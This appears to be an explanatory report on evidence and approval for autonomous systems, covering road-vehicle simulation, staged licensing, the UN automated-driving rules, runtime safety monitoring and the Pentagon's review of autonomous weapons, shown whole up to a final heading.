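Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive on roads. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

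Much of this work consists of scenario tests, such as a child running out between parked cars at various speeds and distances. The share of tests that the van passes is not its failure rate on the road, because testers choose hard cases. To estimate the failure rate, they multiply the chance of failure in each kind of scenario by how often the van will meet it, and add up the results. If a child runs out once every 10,000 km and the van hits one such child in 1,000, this scenario adds one collision per 10 million km. Engineers can measure the chance of hitting the child with several thousand simulated runs, whereas a road test would take tens of millions of kilometres. They still need data from real streets on how often children run out, and the total leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to simulate.

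Errors in the simulator are harder to detect. Suppose it uses the van's dry-road braking rate of 5 m/s² on a wet street, where the real van can brake at only 3 m/s². From 15 m/s, the simulated van stops in 30 m and the real one in 45 m. Every simulated test with a pedestrian 40 m ahead ends safely, although the real van would hit the pedestrian, and running more of these tests would not reveal the error.

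In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. The 3/n rule assumes both work correctly. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the simulator hides a dangerous fault, more runs won't remove that doubt.

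Regulators now have an agreed method for examining simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on ISO/PAS 34506, which covers how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how people use it. For the van, an assessor might compare simulated and real stopping distances, check how engineers control changes to the simulator, and confirm that they use it only for conditions in which they have tested it.

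The standard can support an application under UN Regulation 185, the new rules on automated driving, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. A June proposal, listed in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would be useful because a simulator that is accurate on dry asphalt can be useless on ice.

### When the software changes

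Many versions of Waymo's software contributed to its 271 million miles, although a record strictly applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system.

Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers often group different versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It approves new software through a separate safety process and a safety case, not through the crash record, which it uses later to check them.

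The fleet is now large enough to make this check fairly quick. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, roughly 50 million of them in the last three months. At that rate, a version in service for one month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's past rate implies about 11, so a large decline in safety would soon be visible. Human drivers would have only three or four serious-injury crashes, so a month without any would barely show that the new version is safer than they are. A month provides almost no information about deaths.

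Another reply is to predict the current failure rate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the intervals between failures as engineers fix faults. Further testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, when testers of a command-and-control system increased their total testing time nearly twelvefold, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

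Zhao and colleagues applied eight such growth models to 51 months of reports on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. After they corrected the models for bias in earlier predictions, most predicted a typical gap of 7,000 to 8,000 miles between takeovers. But if the latest update has made the car more dangerous, a growth model's predictions won't reflect the change until the next failure. They therefore recommend these models for planning tests, not for deciding whether a car is safe.

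### When the streets change

Driving in an easy place can make a system look safer than it would be elsewhere. According to Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have serious crashes almost four times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a company could improve its overall rate by driving more in Phoenix. Waymo's local benchmarks mostly solve this problem for comparisons with human drivers, but they can't show how the cars would perform in conditions they haven't driven in. None of its five cities has much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where closed ramps leading to construction sites contributed to the recall described in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

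Waymo's record in Atlanta is some evidence that performance can carry over from one city to another. In its first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than the local benchmark. This makes success in the next warm American city more likely, but it is weak evidence about how the system would perform during a winter in Edinburgh.

Assessors can also give partial credit for miles driven under earlier conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) extended conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, perhaps because weather records show less rain and darkness. With 90 per cent confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about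 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one, even though the move was to easier conditions. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving added almost nothing, because the remaining doubt was about whether the two seasons were comparable.

This seems a sensible compromise between ignoring the old record and accepting all of it. It offers little help to a developer that wants to move from summer to winter, because an assessor would have no good reason to believe the new conditions were at least as safe. The method also doesn't yet cover software changes.

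### Evidence that comes after the risk

A record of real driving can be built only by exposing the public to the system. If a new car killed people three times as often as human drivers do, about nine people would die over the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's test. A regulator would probably stop the test earlier, but only after some of those deaths.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will probably have to decide whether to deploy before they have enough outcome data. They would allow deployment based on a feasible amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, provided the company commits to learning from data on the road. A company that starts with less certainty would have to meet stricter requirements for feedback from the field.

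Expanding a fleet in stages limits the harm while its record is short. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet's safe operation justifies a somewhat larger fleet for the next period. If the vans have a dangerous fault, ten of them will injure fewer people before anyone notices than a thousand would. But the first stage has no road record, so a regulator has to approve it on other evidence.

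Delaying approval can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is persuasive for a fleet with Waymo's injury record but much weaker for a new company, because its cars might be slightly more dangerous than human drivers and would not yet have driven enough miles for the company or the regulator to know.

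## Provisional approval with monitoring in service

A company with no driving record can build one if a regulator lets it start on a small scale. The regulator might allow ten vans on a few quiet streets in summer, watch how they do, and then permit more vans, busier streets or winter driving. If the vans do badly, the regulator can narrow or withdraw the permission. The first permission needs only enough evidence to justify a small risk, but somebody has to keep collecting evidence for as long as the vans drive.

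### A driving licence for a machine

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, developed this idea for military systems. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, compare approval to a driving licence. An examiner grants a licence on limited evidence, such as the applicant's age, a course, a road test and any earlier record, without proof beyond all doubt that the driver is safe. The licence covers only certain vehicles and purposes, so a bus driver needs a different one.

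An authority would likewise license a machine for particular missions, surroundings and ways of operating. The licence would often go to a team of people and machines, because a drone may be dependable under close human control well before it is dependable on its own. The evidence would come as "dependability cases", assurance cases that can also cover security, reliability and mission success.

Tate and colleagues want testers to compare the system's behaviour in each test with a "normative oracle", a separate model of what the system ought to do. For instance, testers might check that a drone's airspeed stays within 3 per cent of its target. They also want monitoring while the system runs and periodic recertification if it learns, and they suggest that an adaptive system may never reach an "end of test phase". Tate and colleagues explain in a companion volume that a system that keeps learning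 is unlikely to perform as it did when first certified.

Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path and has trouble with wind. The authority first licenses it for light winds over flat ground. It then licenses the drone for heavier winds or for ground with trees and poles, but not for both together. It licenses the drone for general use only after that.

A drone could earn a clean record at both middle stages and still be unsafe at the last one. Suppose it plans to pass 4 m from every pole. In light wind it strays by up to 1 m, so it misses the poles. In heavy wind it strays by up to 5 m, but it is over flat ground with nothing to hit. It can crash only when it meets heavy wind and poles together, so the last licence needs its own evidence.

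The comparison with human drivers supports licensing in stages much better than it supports a short test. A driving test can be short because the examiner can assume a lot about any human driver. Someone who stops for a pedestrian on a dry morning will almost certainly recognise one in the rain, but a learned component may not. The van's licence also covers every copy of the software rather than one driver, so a hundred vans can make the same mistake on the same wet evening. On the other hand, a hundred vans that each drive 100 km a day cover a million kilometres in 100 days, which no learner driver could do.

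Tate and colleagues admit that they could not say in advance how to carry out every step of their approach. Parts of it have since entered official guidance. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing repeatedly to build up evidence and to keep checking whether a system deserves trust.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted two versions of the same rules on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal force differs. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 treaty, which the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes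 under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. Both combine several approaches from the earlier sections.

| Requirement | What the van's manufacturer would do |
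|---|---|
| Safety management system | Show auditors how its staff find hazards, control changes and respond to incidents over the system's whole life |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the van poses no unreasonable risk |
| Three kinds of testing | Test the van in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible |
| Data storage | Fit a recorder that keeps safety-relevant data |
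| In-service monitoring and reporting | Track how the vans perform after release and report significant safety events to the authority |

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" and notes its close link to in-service monitoring. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests rather than accept the manufacturer's evidence as it stands.

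The drafters deliberately gave fixed tests a smaller role. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

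This seems the right choice for a system that meets more situations than anyone can list. If the van had to pass 20 published tests, its developers could tune it until it passed all 20, and the authority would learn little about how it handles other situations. But a fixed test has the great advantage of giving much the same result whoever runs it. Two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 treaty the more lenient one's approval can then put the vehicle on the other's roads. Switzerland asked in January whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. According to UNECE session reports, Britain's representative answered that it applies only to the authority that grants the approval.

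### The competent and careful driver

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the rules measure performance against "a competent and careful human driver". That driver is hypothetical, so someone has to describe what they would do.

Britain proposed in May that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, with allowance for national differences. The proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would permit more than one method, including some based on a reference driver and others on behaviour.

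The choice of method could change the verdict on the same crash. One method might compare the van with a reference driver who is assumed to react in one second and then brake at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, this driver needs about 34 m to stop. If a child runs out 25 m ahead of the van and the van hits her, it passes under this method, because the reference driver would have hit her too. A behaviour-based method could instead compare the van with careful drivers on such a street. Many would have slowed down beside a row of parked cars near a school, and by that measure the van failed several seconds before the child appeared. A manufacturer free to choose its method has some reason to choose the more forgiving one, so the authority needs to examine that choice as closely as the test results.

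Other definitions remain open. In May the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed that "other road user" should include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

Regulators have found larger gaps since the vote. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a September paper in which Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. An authority can't easily see why such a model acted as it did, or find the cause after a crash. Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the issues and then consider requirements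 specific to these systems. The van's safety case would need rewriting for such a model, because the case treats detecting a pedestrian and deciding to give way as separate claims.

### When the rules take effect

Reports of the vote disagreed on when the rules would enter into force. UN News expected this in roughly one month. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party, told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027.

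Guichard gives the right date for Regulation 185. Countries have six months from the United Nations notice of 30 July to object, so unless too many do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The notice went out about five weeks after the vote, which may explain the figure of one month. A country can also accept the regulation but announce that it won't apply it yet.

By contrast, the June vote established the Global Technical Regulation at once, but the regulation places no duty on a manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to start that process and to give the World Forum written reasons if it can't adopt the rules.

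Regulation 185 will probably take effect before its guidance is final, leaving authorities with only a draft for perhaps two months. The guidance tells manufacturers and authorities how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide, which matters a great deal because the rules contain few fixed tests. Some countries wanted to finish it early, but others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their own consultations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party sent a version to the World Forum's November session for discussion and planned to submit it for possible adoption in March 2027. The November text covers the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment, among other subjects (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

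The motoring federation FIA welcomed the vote, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the federation's advocacy director described the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

### National and regional rules

The European Union already had a similar system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It originally applied to a few uses, such as shuttles in a defined area and automated valet parking, and only to vehicles built in small series. Limiting the number of vehicles, like limiting the streets or weather they can drive in, caps the harm from a fault that the approval process missed.

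Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the kind of licence Tate and colleagues describe. Ministers authorise a vehicle, must then monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act requires ministers to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide these decisions. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall with these vehicles than without them.

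A system can meet the first of those aims but not the second. Suppose driverless taxis are as safe per kilometre as careful drivers, but so many people switch to them from buses that traffic grows by a tenth. Each taxi would meet the first aim, but the extra traffic could still increase total injuries. Nobody can check the second aim by examining a single vehicle before it is sold, so that aim makes sense only with monitoring.

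China published its planned binding standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which says the standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves with or without a person ready to take over. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

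The United States leaves most of the judgement until after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal agency can later seek a recall. Inside Global Tech noted in May that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. The agency has since begun to update its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

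Vehicles that do not meet an existing standard, for example because they have no steering wheel, need an exemption. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists a temporary exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox. A temporary exemption is the nearest federal equivalent to a provisional licence, although its purpose is to resolve conflicts between unusual vehicles and old rules.

California licenses autonomous vehicles in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, about three weeks after a crash in which one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Without permits to suspend, the state would have had a much slower and weaker remedy.

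### Signs that come before injuries

A provisional licence protects people only if the regulator learns of trouble quickly. Injuries reveal trouble slowly because they are rare. A fleet of 100 vans that together drive 10,000 km a day and injure one person per million kilometres will cause one injury every 100 days on average. If a software update makes the vans ten times as dangerous, the first injury will come after about ten days on average, and one injury is not enough to show that the rate has changed.

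Engineers therefore rely on safety performance indicators, which they attach to claims in the safety case under UL 4600. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as injuries, while leading indicators count earlier signs of danger, such as near misses or pedestrians whom the van detects too late. If each van meets 200 pedestrians a day and detects one in 10,000 too late, the fleet records about two late detections a day. If that rate rose tenfold, the fleet would record about 20, and staff would notice the same day.

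A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. The European Commission tested some on SHRP2, a large American record of people's everyday driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the best was the distance to the vehicle in front, which scored 0.883 on a common measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if an analyst picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the indicator would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision, the time left before two vehicles meet if neither changes speed or direction, scored 0.832.

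This is encouraging, but the drivers were human. People often crash after following too closely or looking away. A driverless van might keep a safe distance from every car and still fail to detect a cyclist, so indicators that work for human drivers may not reveal the ways a machine fails.

### Updating a safety case from live data

An indicator that crosses its threshold shows that a claim is in doubt, but not how much confidence in the claim remains. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to recalculate it as data arrive. Their method gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against, the numbers are:

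belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations, and it shrinks as evidence for or against a claim comes in. The method can therefore distinguish good evidence that a claim is false from a lack of evidence.

Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. They then add some uncertainty, because the test data may not be good enough. In operation, a monitor assesses ten video frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the component misses at least half of the cones within range.

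Each group of ten frames then changes the claim in two steps. First, the method adds the new evidence to the old. Second, if any frames were bad, it moves part of the belief into disbelief as a penalty. The illustrative example below starts with 98 observations in favour of a claim and none against, and assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief from the ten new frames.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
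|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| After ten good frames | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| After eight good and two bad, without the penalty | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| After eight good and two bad, with the penalty | 0.803 | 0.179 | 0.018 |

Two bad frames would barely register in ordinary statistics, but the penalty makes them obvious. Herd and Heinemann argue that the penalty is justified because a violation calls for prompt action, while each clean frame is only weak evidence of safety. Belief recovers slowly, and in this example it takes about 980 good frames in a row to return to 0.98.

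In a driving-simulator test of the method, belief in the claim fell when badly placed cones hid one another and the component missed several, then gradually recovered. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it produced too little evidence.

The method has weaknesses that would matter on a real road. At ten frames a second, 980 frames cover less than two minutes, and most of them show nearly the same scene. The calculation assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, an assumption Herd and Heinemann acknowledge and hope to change. Their monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a good one, so the calculated confidence in the car's cone detection would keep rising on a motorway with no cones.

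Most importantly, the simulator has a list of where every cone is, but a real van has no such list. Its engineers can still find some of its mistakes afterwards. If the van first detects a pedestrian at 20 m, they can often work out from the recording that she was already visible at 40 m. But a pedestrian the van never detects is missing from this indicator unless another sensor registers her or the van hits her. Live updating is therefore better at showing that a known kind of error has become more common than at finding an unknown kind.

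A confidence score tied to a particular claim is more useful to a fleet manager than a stream of alarms. Herd and Heinemann suggest that staff respond only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid constantly switching between restrictions. They think regulators may prefer periodic summaries that record each violation and what the company did about it.

### Approving changes before they happen

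Monitoring will keep revealing faults, and each repair produces software that the regulator has not approved. Companies would delay repairs if every update needed a new application, but if no update needed one, the approval would soon refer to software that is no longer in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other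 significant changes still need one.

The van's developer might ask to retrain the pedestrian detector every month on new images from the same cameras. The plan could require that each new version miss no more pedestrians than the last in each kind of light and weather, and that the developer restore the old version if late detections rise. The plan would not cover driving in snow or a new type of camera.

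Repeated updates also weaken the tests. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 12 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent. Reusing the same test images raises that chance further, because engineers gradually learn which changes improve scores on those images. A sound plan would therefore require fresh test data and a record of every version that failed, including those the developer never meant to release.

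Vehicle regulators have begun to discuss a looser approach. In October the Netherlands presented an "AI management system" to a UN group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would examine how a company handles its data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, and the company would not need a new approval for each model update. Unlike the American change control plan, an audit of a company's processes does not by itself limit what may change or fix the test a change must pass. The American model therefore looks safer for perception software, at least until regulators have seen how companies behave under the Dutch one.

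### The public as test subjects

A legal scholar might object that provisional approval amounts to an experiment on people who never agreed to one, even if the monitoring works.

 Eriksson (2026) makes this case in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of the EU's 2022 regulation published in November.

Eriksson argues that nobody could fully inspect the behaviour of autonomous vehicles in a laboratory, because some of it emerges only when they interact with an open physical environment. On this account, European regulators responded by limiting where the vehicles may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system rather than the workings of its parts, and moving much of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale. Testing and deployment then merge, and the public become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory". Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the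 uncertainty, and that regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the market.

The UN rules share these features, so the objection applies to them too. It is a serious moral objection because pedestrians on the van's route, unlike patients in a drug trial, cannot refuse to take part and do not stand to benefit unless the van is delivering something to them.

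The best defence of provisional approval is that, although it is an experiment on the public, no amount of work before release can remove the uncertainty. A regulator can therefore only choose between a supervised experiment, an unsupervised one and a ban. Society already makes a similar choice with newly qualified drivers, who crash more often than experienced ones and can gain experience only by driving among other people. A ban would also harm people if the vehicles would have turned out safer than the drivers they replace.

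But this reply justifies only an experiment with proper limits. The regulator should publish the results and decide in advance what would end the trial. For example, it could suspend the vans' licence at the third injury within the first 500,000 km. If the vans were as safe as human drivers who injure one person per million kilometres, this rule would suspend them by mistake about 1 per cent of the time. If they were ten times as dangerous, it would suspend them about 88 per cent of the time. Ten vans that each drive 100 km a day would take 500 days to cover the 500,000 km.

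The same rule would stop a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers only 8 per cent of the time. Lengthening the second stage to 5 million km, with a limit of ten injuries, would raise that to about 54 per cent, but ten people would be hurt before the regulator acted. Staged licences therefore protect well against a disastrous vehicle but poorly against one moderately worse than the drivers it replaces. For the second kind, the regulator depends on leading indicators and the strength of the safety case it accepted at the start.

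## Military approval by testing, senior review and command judgement

Armed forces test autonomous weapons and review them before use, but they also leave part of the decision to commanders, who choose when and where to use each one. A defence ministry at war often can't hold a weapon back until its record improves, as a vehicle regulator can by keeping ten vans on quiet streets, because the troops the weapon would protect are already under attack.

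### Why armed forces reason differently

An enemy changes the conditions on purpose. The van in the earlier example fails only when six conditions coincide, which happened once in a million scenes. An enemy who discovered the combination that fools a weapon could produce it every day.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test of this kind in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The data from the first six days were otherwise sound, but they included nobody who was trying to hide.

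Keeping a weapon out of service can also lead to deaths. Suppose 100 drones attack a base over six months. The current gun would stop 80, and the other 20 would kill four people. A new autonomous gun would stop 95, and the other five would kill one person, but the gun's mistakes would kill another. Six more months of testing would lead to two more deaths. But if the enemy learned to trick the new gun into firing at friendly aircraft, and the gun's mistakes killed more than three people, the old gun would be safer. Road regulators face a similar trade-off, but without an enemy trying to cause more mistakes.

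Armed forces also have a formal way to accept residual risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. A programme manager can accept a low risk, but only a senior acquisition executive can accept a high one, and a representative of the future users must agree first. Commanders then decide when to use the system in each operation. They might switch the gun on when the perimeter is empty and off whenever a friendly helicopter is due. Soldiers have agreed to face some danger, but civilians near the base, like the pedestrians on the van's route, have not.

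### Which weapons need senior review

The American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. Breaking Defense reported that an official called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley for any rocket launcher of a certain model is autonomous.

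| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously | No |
| Supervised by an operator, and defends a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people | No |
| Supervised by an operator, and defends deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects | No |
| Autonomous, and uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects | No |
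| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. It also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House of Representatives has a plan to make the Pentagon write guidelines for such software.

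The launcher-hunting drone would need both reviews. Before formal development, it would need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers check the test results, the operators' training, a full legal review and the plans for monitoring the drone in service.

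The exemption for defensive weapons reflects how little time their operators have. If 20 rockets land in 15 seconds and an operator needs three seconds to judge each one, judging them all would take a minute. In practice, the operator supervises the whole engagement and stops it if something looks wrong. That is a reasonable basis for lighter review, though the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were also defensive systems with human operators.

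The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to abuse because it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not on what it can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Commanders need the extra approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but in some cases a software setting may be all that prevents them from doing so without it.

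In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a recent law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, why, and how long it expects the waiver to last. The public knows little about how the reviews have gone, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has said little about which weapons have been through them.

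### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive is best known for requiring that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. An officer who sends the drone to a valley for 30 minutes, knowing that it will attack any launcher it finds there, may have exercised enough judgement.

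How much judgement is enough depends on the weapon and the place. The hardest question is whether the drone might strike civilians. An officer who knows that the valley is empty of them can answer it before launch, but over a town with a lorry park would have to leave it to the drone's image recognition. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The vagueness is useful because one rule has to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts on land. But it also means that two reviewers could disagree about the same design, and the text wouldn't settle it.

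### What testing must show

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will meet three requirements. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or get further instructions from an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep the chance and consequences of failure low.

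For the launcher-hunting drone, testers might jam its navigation, set out inflatable decoys, drive civilian lorries through the valley and check that it ends its hunt at the 30-minute limit. They must also look for behaviour that nobody predicted, attack the software as a hacker would, and show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as never engaging a target. A drone that never fired would make no unintended attacks, but it couldn't carry out its mission. The directive leaves reviewers to decide what level is acceptable and, unlike UL 4600, doesn't require a written argument connecting the test results to the decision. The evidence-based licences that Tate and colleagues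 proposed would have supplied that argument.

### When the weapon or the enemy changes

After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must test any change to make sure it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. The directive describes such changes in terms of operating states and the moves between them. The drone might have four states: search, track, attack and return. Suppose an update lets it go from attack straight back to search so it can look for another launcher. This adds a new move between existing states, and under the directive such a change may require new tests of the whole system.

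This suits conventional software better than learned components. If engineers retrain the drone's image recognition, the drone keeps the same four states and moves, but it may start to mistake fuel lorries for launchers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version mistakes fewer than one lorry in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. At ten flights a day, with one lorry in each, that would take 300 days. Testing with recorded images is much quicker, but it helps only if the images resemble what the drone will see after the enemy has changed its camouflage.

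A weapon needs a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those that the officials approved. Because the list includes countermeasures, an approval can lapse even when nobody has changed the weapon. But the directive doesn't define how large a difference is substantial, and those best placed to notice one often have the most immediate need for the weapon.

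### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had published no new directive or testing rules, so the 2023 text remained the public version. A revision could exist in secret, although the memorandum provides for a classified annex, not a classified directive.

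The memorandum suggests what a revision might contain. It calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", which goes further than most civil rules. This is the right aim for a weapon that will meet an inventive enemy, but testers can only sample such conditions. The memorandum refers to respect for the chain of command but doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon could respect the chain of command even if its operators had very little control after launching it.

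Under another clause of the memorandum, contracts must prevent suppliers from materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help anyone who has to keep an approval up to date, because a company could not quietly update the drone's image recognition and leave the test results describing an older version. The memorandum also called for standard testing and verification methods within 120 days, by 3 October, to be published only "where appropriate".

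A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the risk of enemies manipulating its weapons, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked for any assessment of whether adversaries might use an incident to damage American access to foreign bases, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff who work on civilian harm.

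These are good questions for an approval authority because several concern evidence that ordinary testing doesn't produce. A weapon might pass every trial on an American range and still be a poor choice for a base in a country that would expel American forces after one accident.

### What Congress has proposed

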